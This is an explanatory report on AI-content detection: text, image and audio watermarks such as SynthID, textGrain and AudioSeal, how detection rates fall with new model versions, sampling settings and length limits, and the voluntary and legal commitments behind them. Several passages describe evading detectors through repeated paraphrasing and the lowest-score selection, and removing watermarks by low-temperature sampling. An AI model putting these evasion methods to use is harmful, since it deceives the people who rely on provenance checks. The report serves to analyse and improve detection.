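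Critics put more weight on OpenAI's commercial interests. The Decoder suggested that a working detector could threaten the company's business if people value AI text less. Willison argued that watermarking would be ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because someone determined to cheat could use another company's model. Columbia Journalism Review contrasted the unreleased tool with AI companies' 2023 commitments to the White House, which included developing ways to show users when content is AI-generated. OpenAI has a stronger defence on this point than on the commercial one, because the commitment quoted in its case study covers "audio or visual content" and so did not clearly oblige the company to watermark text.

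OpenAI's reasons are compatible with the commercial explanation, because a watermark that people can easily remove brings fewer benefits and gives the company less reason to risk losing users. Events in 2026 suggest that competition and regulation mattered a great deal. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI still described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", but it announced a watermark anyway because EU law requires developers to make AI text identifiable.

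*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not make the new watermark a global default, and that the company said starting with the EU would let it learn from real use. The plan also limits the commercial risk, since OpenAI's main competitors have to meet the same requirement there.

Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from future Claude models worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Some users objected, even though other major developers were introducing watermarks too. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool should not sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about a text's origin. Anthropic says it found no effect on content, creativity or readability in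 internal tests.

### False accusations and evasion

Developers may also hesitate to offer a detector because people rely on it too much. OpenAI drew this lesson from its withdrawn 2023 text classifier. In the case study, OpenAI wrote that it would be cautious until the benefits of such methods were "significantly greater than the risk of over-confidence". It initially limited access to its DALL·E 3 classifier partly to avoid promising too much.

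Retraining reduces the risk of false accusations only if it lowers the false positive rate. A higher detection rate could even make users trust positive results more than they should. False accusations may also do more damage when they come from the developer's own tool, because people may assume that the company can recognise its own output.

Another argument against a public detector is that people can use it to evade detection, by rewriting a text until the detector no longer flags it. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this on passages of about 300 tokens that carried an earlier text watermark. Without paraphrasing, the detector caught up to 99.3% of the passages at a false positive rate of 1%. After two rounds of automatic paraphrasing, it caught less than half. When the researchers paraphrased each passage five times and kept the version with the lowest detection score, it caught less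 than 10%.

The same method worked against most of the detectors for unmarked text in their study, even with only five queries per passage. Retraining does not prevent this, because an evader can query the new detector too. A developer can limit queries or restrict access, but it then loses some of the benefit of a public tool.

Fear of evasion doesn't explain the cases in this report very well. ElevenLabs let anyone use its speech classifier, even after the notice about v3. OpenAI restricts its text watermark detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, but its tool for images and audio is public. According to Rijo, OpenAI attributes the restriction to "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

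### The cost of keeping a classifier up to date

Maintaining a free classifier takes staff time even if computing is cheap, because someone has to collect new human and competitor samples, test every model version and explain the results to users. This upkeep is a plausible reason for a company to leave an old tool unchanged, though OpenAI did not mention upkeep when it withdrew its text classifier. Adding a notice, as ElevenLabs did for v3, costs far less than retraining a classifier.

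A watermark moves much of this work from the detector to the generator. In an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带"暗号"* (樊, 2026), Xiang Li, the lead researcher on OpenAI's new text watermark, textGrain, explained that it changes only how the model samples words and does not depend on the model's pretraining. OpenAI can therefore add it to a new model without first collecting that model's output and training a classifier on it. The watermark may still need some adjustment. Li warned that settings tuned for English would not transfer directly to Chinese, because the two languages differ in vocabulary and in how predictable their words are.

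## Watermark detectors and the model versions they cover

A watermark detector works on a new model as soon as the developer adds the same signal to that model's output. The content it misses is usually older, generated before the developer introduced the watermark, whereas a classifier tends to miss content from models released after the classifier.

### How SynthID-Text marks a text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is a well-documented text watermark, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains that it changes only how a program samples the next token from the model's probabilities.

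1. The program combines the last four tokens with a secret key and hashes them, which gives a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number is the seed.
2. The seed determines a set of scores for every possible next token. Each score is 0 or 1, and there is one for each round of a knockout tournament.
3. The program draws candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates.
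4. The program pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round advances, and chance decides ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. That would require about a billion candidates per token, so they describe a faster way to compute the result.

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate every seed and score, then takes the average over all T tokens and m rounds:

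Score = (sum of all the 0-or-1 scores) / (m × T)

Unmarked text averages about 0.5, because its author chose the words without regard to the key. Marked text averages higher, because the watermarking favored tokens with high scores. Calculating the average doesn't require the language model. The researchers used the same method on two sizes of Google's Gemma model and on a model from another company, Mistral.

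A developer also has little reason to leave this watermark out of a new model. Averaged over all possible seeds, each token keeps its original probability. In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the share of positive ratings differed by only 0.01% between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Watermarking slowed one Gemma model by 0.57%, and this percentage shrinks as models grow because the watermark takes the same amount of computing at any model size.

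### Why sampling settings and confident models matter

The watermark can influence a choice only when there is some entropy, meaning the model has more than one plausible next token. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one good answer. The candidates in the tournament are then all the same token, so the tournament doesn't affect the output.

A simplified watermark with a single round shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the model always chooses between two words, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The program draws two candidates, which are the same word 68% of the time, and the winner's score then averages 0.5. The other 32% of the time they differ, and the winner's score averages 0.75 because at least one of two random scores is a 1 three times out of four. The overall average is 0.58.

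Temperature is a setting that controls how predictable the model's choices are. Lowering it makes the most likely word even more likely, so the two candidates differ less often. The table shows the result for texts of 200 tokens at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Temperature | Probability of the likelier word | Average score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.58 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 0.55 | 20% |
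| 0.5 | 94% | 0.53 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.50 | 1% |

The real SynthID-Text uses many more rounds than this example and would do better, but its signal also weakens as entropy falls. The settings for top-K and nucleus sampling, top_k and top_p, can remove the watermark entirely. This happens with top_k at 1, or with top_p at 0.7 in this example, because only the more likely word remains.

Changing the sampling method also defeated a GPT-2 classifier, but OpenAI could fix that by retraining it. When a low temperature prevents the watermark from influencing the words, improving the detector later cannot help because the text contains no watermark signal to detect.

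For the same reason, the detection rate can fall when a developer releases a better model, even if the watermark and key stay the same. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can also reduce entropy. If a new model in the simplified example gave the likelier word a probability of 88% instead of 80%, the detector would need more than twice as much text for equally strong evidence.

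A developer can compensate by strengthening the watermark. SynthID-Text has a setting that lets more than two candidates compete in each match, which makes detection easier but reduces the quality of the text. *TTMark* (2026) proposes marking pairs of tokens instead of single ones, to also use the uncertainty about the second token. In its tests, this improved detection in low-entropy conditions. But a developer that adopted a new scheme would have to keep the old detector for text it had already marked.

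### SynthID for images and audio

Google's image watermark does not depend on how the generator works. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes one neural network, the encoder, that slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and another, the decoder, that checks images for those changes. The researchers train both networks on images altered in everyday ways, such as cropping or compression, while limiting how much the encoder may change the picture. After training, they set the decoder's threshold to give the false positive rate they want.

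An encoder like Google's could still have marked OpenAI's images after the move from DALL·E 3 to 4o image generation, because it receives only the finished picture.

This independence was one of Google's main reasons for choosing the method, because the company wanted to mark everything its current and future image models produced. Some other watermarks work inside the generation process, which ties them to a particular architecture or version. Gowal and colleagues argue that using them for many models would require many detectors, or one detector trained to recognise every kind of mark. SynthID-Image can instead distinguish between models or customers with a short hidden message, called the payload. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image.

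SynthID-O had a detection rate above 99% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over many kinds of alteration at their most damaging tested settings. The rate was above 98% for combinations of alterations. These are Google's own tests, and they measure how well the watermark lasts in images that carry it, not how many images in circulation carry it.

Detection rates still depend on what the images show. Gowal and colleagues found that logos, pixel art, black-and-white photographs and pictures with slow colour gradients are harder to mark invisibly, and a developer may decide not to mark some of them. A new generator used mainly for logos could therefore have a lower detection rate than its predecessor, which the developer could measure before release.

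A developer can update its decoder at any time, but it can't change the watermark in images already in circulation, so it must keep a decoder that recognises that watermark. Google expects to improve its encoder over the years and therefore to have to detect several versions of the watermark at once. This will take more computing power and make it harder to decide what counts as a positive result. Security weaknesses may also carry over from one version to the next.

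Gowal and colleagues write that their conclusions about deployment also apply to audio. One practical difference is speed, because an image has to be finished before the encoder can start, whereas software can watermark audio or video largely in parallel with generation.

### Why older content is now the problem

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, the OpenAI API and the coding tool Codex, and previewed its public verification tool. On 31 July it extended both to audio and let programmers run the checks through the Content Provenance API. The verification page now also accepts PDFs.

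OpenAI warns in its API documentation that a "not_detected" result may mean the content came from "a legacy generation model". By contrast, ElevenLabs' 2025 notice warned users about a new model, v3.

The dates in OpenAI's announcement show which images are affected.

| When OpenAI's model made the image | Content Credentials | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | no | no |
| From 2024 to May 2026 | yes, after OpenAI added them to the model | no |
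| Since May 2026 | yes, if supported | yes, if supported |

A screenshot of a ChatGPT image from 2025 contains neither signal, because it lacks the metadata and OpenAI had not yet started watermarking. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 classifier might have recognised a screenshot of a DALL·E 3 image, but OpenAI does not list a classifier among the tool's checks. ElevenLabs, by contrast, kept its old classifier as a fallback for unmarked audio.

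Older audio may have a similar problem even if OpenAI watermarked it. The company previously used an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model. The API documentation lists SynthID as the only audio signal, so a recording that carries only the earlier watermark would probably get a negative result.

OpenAI could run the SynthID encoder on old images it still stores, but that would not change copies people have already downloaded. To watermark unmarked text, the developer would have to generate the wording again.

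How far back a detector can reach depends on when the company started watermarking. Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023 and was marking Gemini's text by October 2024. Anthropic began marking Claude's text on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). OpenAI announced its text watermark two months later, so most of the text ChatGPT has produced predates any watermark that OpenAI's detector can find.

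Even a positive result may not identify the model version. Content Credentials can include the model's name and the time of generation, but the API may leave both fields empty when it finds a SynthID watermark. Someone with only a screenshot of a marked image might therefore learn that it came from OpenAI but not which generator made it.

### Claude's watermark, model by model

Anthropic describes its coverage more specifically than OpenAI does. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the text watermark on Anthropic's own platforms, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 support it from launch, and Anthropic is adding it to earlier models.

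A model's name alone is not enough to tell whether a text should carry the mark. Anthropic warns that text may be unmarked if a model generated it before Anthropic added support for that model. Two essays by Claude Opus 4.5 can give different results if one was generated before the change and the other after it. The table does not list when support began, so an investigator who knew both the model and the date of an essay might still not know whether to expect the mark.

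Coverage can also depend on where the user accessed the model. Most of the listed models carry the watermark when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The exception is Opus 3, which the table lists only for Anthropic's own platforms.

Text from six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) also "may not reliably carry" the watermark if a programmer changes temperature, top_p or top_k from its default value. Anthropic does not explain why. The most likely reason is lower entropy, since programmers often use these settings to make output more predictable. But that would not explain why the newer models have no such warning. Anthropic may apply the watermark differently in those models, or may not let users change the settings.

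The watermark covers the words Claude chooses, regardless of who had the ideas. A translation by Claude carries it because Claude chose every word, but a text in which Claude corrected only the grammar may not, because nearly all the words are still the writer's. Factual passages and code also carry less of the watermark than other prose because, as with "2 + 2 =", there are often few plausible choices for what comes next. So a new Claude model that customers used mostly for programming could have a low detection rate even with full support for the watermark.

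### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Like SynthID-Text, it uses a secret key and the preceding words to influence which token comes next. The main difference is that OpenAI explicitly limits how much the key may restrict the model's choice of tokens.

Xiang Li explained the idea to 樊 with a sentence about the weather. The model is equally likely to continue with "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged across all keys, each word still has a 50% probability, but someone who knows the key can detect the preference. Without a key, the choice has 1 bit of entropy. With the key fixed, it has 0.88 bits, so the watermark has used about 12% of the available randomness.

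In Gumbel-max, an earlier watermark by Scott Aaronson, the key and the context determine the next word, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. TextGrain avoids this by choosing each word partly at random.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) shows mathematically that this design increases the amount of text needed for detection. Let Δ be the total probability that the model gives to all tokens except the most likely one. In long texts, the amount needed to detect Gumbel-max grows in proportion to 1/Δ, while the amount needed for the basic form of textGrain grows in proportion to 1/Δ². If a new model is more certain, with Δ half as large, Gumbel-max needs twice as much text and textGrain needs four times as much. TextGrain could therefore be more sensitive to the falling entropy of better models.

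OpenAI reports more favourable results from its own tests, saying that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID for text. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison. Both the mathematical result and OpenAI's may be right, because the mathematical one applies as texts become very long and Δ becomes very small.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also found that limiting the use of randomness does not in itself make detection harder. They built another watermark with the same limit that remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not. TextGrain's weakness comes from the fixed number of options through which its key can influence a word. The researchers also propose a better statistical test that uses the same token scores as the detector in OpenAI's technical report. If the test works as well in practice, OpenAI could better detect text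 it has already marked without changing the watermark.

OpenAI published these detection rates, for a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Text | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, before editing | 92% |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 17% |
| Mathematics | "substantially lower" |

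The watermark seems easier to detect in psychology texts, since OpenAI's detection rates were lower in its tests of different languages, although those texts may also have differed in length. The low rate for mathematics fits the entropy explanation, because a formula leaves little choice of wording. Rewriting weakens the signal, as it does with other text watermarks.

These rates apply only to text that carries the watermark, which by default means eligible output from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU. API customers can switch it on only for certain models. Rijo points out that OpenAI's documents did not identify those models or the conditions that make ChatGPT or Codex output eligible.

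These limits can matter more than the detector's quality. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 texts written with ChatGPT, of which 100 carry the watermark. A detector that catches 95% of marked texts would flag only about 95 of the 1,000, plus a few false positives.

### Who can use the detectors

The public can check images and audio much more easily than text.

| Detector | What it checks | Who can use it |
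|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verification tool | Images, audio and PDFs from OpenAI | Everyone |
| OpenAI's text detector | textGrain watermarks | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Claude's watermark detector | Claude's text | Eligible organisations and selected businesses |
| Claude Content Checker | Content Credentials in files from Claude | Everyone |
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID watermarks from Google and several partners | Everyone, since 7 October 2026 |

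Google's detector has the widest coverage of the five, but it can't read every watermark based on Google's methods. Anthropic says each AI has its own key, so a detector with Google's key would find no watermark in Claude's text.

Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to expand access. The Next Web reports that in August the company promised a free public detection API. OpenAI considers applications for its text detector case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, and does not identify the user or reveal the conversation.

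Restricted access makes it harder to tell whether detection has worsened with a new model. Anyone can run images from two OpenAI models through the public tool and compare the results, but only approved users can do the same for text. The investor Bill Gurley objected that if only Anthropic can read its watermark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". As of mid-August, Anthropic had not published the watermark's false positive or false negative rate, which The Next Web considered the most important missing figure.

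### What can still go wrong with a new version

The simplest failure is a product that ships without the watermark. A developer may leave it out of a new feature, or a cloud partner may run the model with software that does not yet support watermarking. OpenAI warns that its coverage of images and audio can vary by product and file type. The developer can add the watermark later, but everything generated before then remains unmarked.

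Changing the watermark key can also break detection. A developer might change it because someone has learned enough about the old key to forge or remove the watermark, both of which Dathathri and colleagues list as unsolved problems. A SynthID-Text detector with the old key would calculate the wrong seeds for new text, so the average score would be about 0.5, the same as for human writing. To detect both old and new text, the new detector has to try both keys, and the false positives add up as they do when a developer runs a separate classifier for each version.

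A change in how the model splits text into tokens would have a similar effect. SynthID-Text calculates each seed from the last four tokens. If the new model treats "watermark" as one token and the old model treated it as two, a detector that still splits text the old way will calculate different seeds from those used to generate the text. The developer can avoid this by having the detector try each way of splitting the text, but this again adds checks and false positives.

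Even a change meant only to make the model faster can weaken the watermark. In speculative sampling, a small model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues developed two ways to combine this with SynthID-Text. One preserves detectability but may slow generation, while the other preserves speed but may make the watermark harder to detect. A company that switched to the faster method could lower its detection rate without changing the model, the key or the detector.

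## How much of a text, recording or image a detector examines

A detector can also miss content because it examines too little of it. Developers document three kinds of length limit. A minimum is the least material a tool needs to give a reliable result. A cap is the largest file a tool accepts, so users have to shorten or split anything bigger. In silent truncation, a tool accepts a long file but examines only part of it, and the result doesn't show that the rest was ignored.

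### Minimums, caps and truncation

Minimum lengths apply mostly to text. OpenAI called its 2023 text classifier "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters, or about 170 English words. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires developers to watermark text unless it is "very short", which currently means under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The online demo of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector carried a warning that results only started to become accurate after 50 tokens. When the blogger behind AI Weirdness entered just 36 tokens from their own book, the demo rated them 92.99% "fake".

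Most limits on how much a detector examines apply to recordings. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists the limits for checks in its Gemini app, and OpenAI's developer documentation lists similar ones.

| Tool or rule | Limit | Kind | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 detector | 510 tokens in OpenAI's tests | Longer texts must be cut or split | November 2019 | OpenAI |
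| 2023 text classifier | "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters | Minimum | January 2023 | OpenAI |
| ElevenLabs' speech classifier | First minute of the upload | Truncation | 2025 | ElevenLabs |
| EU rule for text watermarks | Applies from 200 tokens | Minimum | June 2026 | *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* |
| OpenAI's API | Audio up to 60 seconds, files up to 50 MiB | Cap | 2026 | OpenAI |
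| Google's Gemini app | Audio under 1 hour, video under 90 seconds, files up to 100 MB | Cap | Current | Google |

The GPT-2 detector examines at most 510 tokens of a text because it is built on RoBERTa, which processes up to 512 tokens at a time, including two that mark the start and end of the text. The demo displayed the number of tokens behind each prediction, so users could see how much of a text it had used. In OpenAI's tests, accuracy passed 90% at about 100 tokens, so 510 tokens were enough for detecting GPT-2's own output.

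The EU's 200-token rule determines which texts developers must mark, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector will find the mark. OpenAI's textGrain detector caught about 80% of marked 200-token psychology texts. The code containing the rule says watermarks may be less reliable in shorter texts and requires developers to report how accuracy varies with length and size. Its drafters expect the 200-token threshold to fall as methods improve. Google DeepMind has said its text watermark can already work on as few as three sentences. The EU threshold and Google DeepMind's claim can both be right, because the minimum length depends on how strong the watermark is, how predictable the text is and how many false positives the user will accept.

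A cap is inconvenient, but users know about it. OpenAI's 60-second limit applies to the decoded audio, so compressing a long recording doesn't get around it. Someone with an hour of audio would have to send 60 clips, and each check adds another chance of a false positive. If the false positive rate were 0.1% per clip, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 6%. Google accepts an audio recording of just under an hour in one check, but it limits users to about five minutes of video in any 24 hours, so checking a two-hour film in full would take about 24 days.

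Truncation is more misleading, because the user gets a result that seems to cover the whole file. ElevenLabs states the one-minute limit on the classifier's page, but someone who overlooks that line or hears the score from somebody else won't know about it. Suppose a ten-minute recording contains one minute of synthetic speech, starting at a random point. The chance that any of it falls within the first minute is only one in nine. The user could upload the synthetic passage separately, but only if they already suspected it.

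### Why length matters

The text watermark in Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, shows how evidence builds up with length. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and then makes the green tokens more likely. A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts the green tokens and calculates a score:

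z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens in the text, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person who doesn't know the lists would use about γT green tokens by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over that number, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text. A threshold of z = 4 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

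Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and 60% of the tokens in marked text are green. The table shows the average score and the approximate detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.33.

| Text | Green tokens | z | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 marked tokens | 30 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 200 marked tokens | 120 | 2.8 | 70% |
| 1,000 marked tokens | 600 | 6.3 | over 99.9% |
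| 1,000 tokens, of which 200 are marked | 520 | 1.3 | 14% |

The surplus grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, so quadrupling the text doubles the score.

Real watermarks can be much stronger than this example. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token texts with a small language model, OPT-1.3B, and an average of 159.5 tokens per text were green. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts at the strict threshold of z = 4. All the texts it missed were in the quarter of the sample with the lowest entropy, meaning the most predictable texts.

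The number of tokens can overstate how much evidence a text contains. If "Obama" is on the green list after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name 30 times gains 30 green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. This prevents some false positives, but a repetitive text of 1,000 tokens then provides less evidence than a varied one.

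The formula is also less accurate for very short texts. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that the z-test assumes a normal distribution, an approximation suited to large samples. For example, if a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 16-token text needs 11 green tokens to pass z = 4. The exact probability of reaching 11 by chance is about 29 in 100,000, roughly nine times the normal distribution's estimate. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that z-scores produce more false positives than expected. A detector can avoid this error by calculating the exact probability, but a short text still contains little evidence.

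### Marked passages inside longer texts

When someone pastes a marked passage into their own writing, the detector can do worse by examining more text, as the last row of the table shows. The 200 marked tokens would score 2.8 by themselves. The 800 human tokens add nothing to the surplus of green tokens, but they more than double the standard deviation, so the score for the whole document falls to 1.3.

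Anthropic warns that text from Claude may carry no detectable mark once someone has mixed it into other writing. Text that Claude has proofread is a more extreme case, because no passage contains many of Claude's words.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested mixed documents by inserting 150 watermarked tokens into human passages to make 600-token texts. The AUC stayed above 0.95, much better than the example above would suggest, because their watermark was stronger. They also asked volunteers to rewrite watermarked texts to remove the watermark. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise these rewritten texts at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

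The same study proposes a method called WinMax for finding marked passages in long documents. The detector searches for the continuous stretch with the highest z-score instead of scoring the whole text. For the 1,000-token document, that stretch would probably include most of the 200 marked tokens and exclude most of the human ones.

### The price of many windows

A search like this tests many stretches, or windows, and each one can produce a false positive. Suppose a detector divides a one-minute recording into 60 one-second windows and tests each at a false positive rate of 1%. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in an unmarked recording is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. To keep the rate for the whole recording at 1%, the rate for each window has to fall to about 0.017%. If the detector uses a z-score, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.6.

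The higher threshold cancels much of the benefit when the watermark is weak. For example, a 12,000-token document might contain 200 marked tokens, 60% of them green, and a detector might divide it into 60 windows of 200 tokens.

| What the detector tests | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The marked passage alone | 2.33 | 70% |
| All 60 windows | 3.6 | 22% |
| The whole document at once | 2.33 | 2.5% |

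The 22% is for a marked passage that exactly fills one window. If the passage lies half in one window and half in the next, each contains only 100 marked tokens and the detector will almost certainly miss both. Overlapping windows reduce this problem but require more tests. Neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so their results are correlated and the threshold doesn't need to rise as much as it would for the same number of separate windows.

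With a strong watermark, the higher threshold hardly matters. A fully watermarked window of 200 tokens would score about 8.5 if 80% of its tokens were green, as in the OPT-1.3B test.

Checking each window also takes computing time. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in WavMark, an earlier audio watermark. WavMark hides 32 bits in each second of sound, 10 of which form a fixed pattern that marks where the message starts. The detector tries to read a message, moves forward by 0.05 seconds if it doesn't find the pattern, and tries again. In a minute of unmarked audio, it makes nearly 1,200 attempts. If the bits it read were random, about one attempt per minute of audio would match the pattern by chance.

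San Roman and colleagues designed a different watermark, AudioSeal, whose detector doesn't need to search in this way. It processes the recording once and gives a separate probability that each audio sample, one of the 16,000 measurements in a second of sound, is watermarked. During training, the researchers removed the watermark from random parts of each clip or replaced those parts with silence or other recordings, so the detector learned to recognise where the watermark starts and stops. It was up to 100 times faster than earlier methods.

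AudioSeal can still miss a short passage if the user wants only one answer for the whole file, because it averages the probabilities over the recording and flags the file only if the average exceeds 0.5. If five seconds of a one-minute clip carry the watermark and the detector recognises them perfectly, the average is only about 0.08. The file then passes as unmarked, although the detailed output shows which five seconds are synthetic. Lowering this threshold would catch more such clips but could also increase false positives.

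A detector that reports locations within a file can avoid some of this loss. In Google's example, the Gemini app finds SynthID in a video's audio between 10 and 20 seconds but nowhere in the picture. Google cautions that the watermark may not cover the whole segment the app reports. Under the EU code, developers may report which parts of a file their AI generated or changed, but they don't have to.

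### Resizing and cropping images

An image classifier may discard most of an image before analyzing it, because many classifiers accept only one input size. The standard version of CLIP ViT-L/14, the vision model behind the best detector in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 experiment, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 has about 21 times as many pixels, so the software has to shrink or crop it first.

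Shrinking an image keeps the whole scene but removes fine detail. For example, a generator might leave a faint pattern in which brightness alternates between 101 and 99 from one pixel to the next. Halving the image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels turns every pair into 100, which erases the pattern. The traces of upsampling that many classifiers look for repeat every two pixels, so shrinking is especially likely to remove them. A detector can still use coarser traces, such as unnatural lighting or texture, which may be why some models with a small input work well.

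Cropping preserves fine detail, but a crop of 224 by 224 pixels covers less than 5% of the example image. That may be enough if AI generated the whole image, because the same traces probably appear throughout. If someone used AI only to replace a face near the edge, a crop from the centre would miss it. A detector can examine many crops, but it then has the same problem with false positives as a detector that searches a recording in windows.

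Watermark detectors for images are less sensitive to resizing, because developers can train the watermark to withstand it, but their results still depend on what the user uploads. Google advises users to crop screenshots tightly around the image and not to upload collages, probably because the surrounding page, like human text around a marked passage, contains no watermark. Google also warns that small edits may not leave a detectable watermark. Metadata is more fragile, and OpenAI lists resizing among the changes that can break Content Credentials.

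### Whether length limits widen the version gap

These experiments measured how detection changes with length and with the share of marked text, but not whether length limits make newer models' output harder to detect. Any effect on the version gap is therefore an inference. In the second study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran most of their tests on a single model with 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's figures for 200 and 400 tokens come from the system it was using in 2026.

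Newer models can write longer documents, but this alone shouldn't lower the detection rate. If AI wrote a whole 5,000-token report, its first 510 tokens contain as much evidence as a 510-token essay by the same model. A watermark detector with no length limit would do better on the report than on the essay.

A fixed window causes more trouble when a new model carries a weaker signal. In the second study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a formula for the number of tokens at which the average score reaches a chosen threshold:

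T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

Here ε is the proportion by which green tokens exceed the number expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green and 60% of the tokens in a text are, ε is 0.2, and reaching z = 4 takes 400 tokens. If a more predictable new model lowers the share of green tokens to 55%, ε is 0.1 and reaching the same score takes 1,600. A detector without a length limit could still recognise a long text from the new model. If a detector examined only 510 tokens, its average score would fall from 4.5 to 2.3, however long the text was. Examining more text would not necessarily help an outdated classifier, though.

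Mixed human and AI work probably matters more than longer outputs. As people use AI to edit their own drafts or to add a synthetic sentence to a real recording, the AI's share of each file falls, and more of that share may lie outside the part the detector examines. ElevenLabs' classifier would miss a synthetic sentence in the third minute of an interview even if the company had retrained it on every model. This change in use may coincide with new model releases, but it would also affect detection of older models' output.

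Differences in text length can also look like a gap between model versions. In the example with 60% green tokens, the detection rate is 70% for texts of 200 tokens and 18% for texts of 50. Someone who compared 200-token texts from an old model with 50-token texts from a new one could report a drop of 52 percentage points, even if both models used the same watermark.

ElevenLabs' classifier had both problems in 2025, when its page listed the one-minute limit and the notice about Eleven v3. Either could have caused a low score for a ten-minute v3 podcast that opened with a human presenter. To measure the version gap separately, a tester would need clips of the same script from v3 and an older model, all similar in length and under a minute.

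## Whether laws and pledges can cover future model versions

European and Californian rules on detection did not apply until August 2026, so ElevenLabs did not break them when it released Eleven v3 in June 2025. Before then, the most prominent commitment was a voluntary pledge that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The newer rules cover future models mainly by requiring developers to mark what each model generates, but they set no minimum detection rate.

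### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the commitments on 21 July 2023, the day after OpenAI withdrew its text classifier. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) uses the same wording on watermarks for a second group, which signed in September. ElevenLabs was in neither group.

OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the companies' commitment to develop watermarks, provenance data or both for audio and visual content from publicly available systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". The companies also agreed to develop tools or programming interfaces that determine whether content came from their systems.

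The first part covers future models, but only once a company has a working watermark, and the text sets no deadline for building one. A company could also comply with signed metadata alone, even though a screenshot removes it. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says that where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. A company could therefore argue that the promise doesn't cover a later model that is smaller and cheaper.

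The part about detection tools doesn't mention model versions. OpenAI arguably kept this promise by building a classifier for DALL·E 3, and the wording didn't oblige it to extend the tool to 4o image generation. The text also doesn't require companies to open their tools to the public or publish error rates. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted within days that the commitment set no precise standard for watermarking.

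OpenAI and Google eventually released public tools. OpenAI offered its DALL·E 3 classifier to selected researchers ten months after the pledge and opened a public verification tool after 34 months. Google announced its image watermark within weeks but took more than three years to open its detector to everyone.

The pledge may also have expired. The companies intended it to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not specify whose regulations. A company could argue that the rules of August 2026 have replaced it, at least where they apply.

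### The EU's duty to mark AI output

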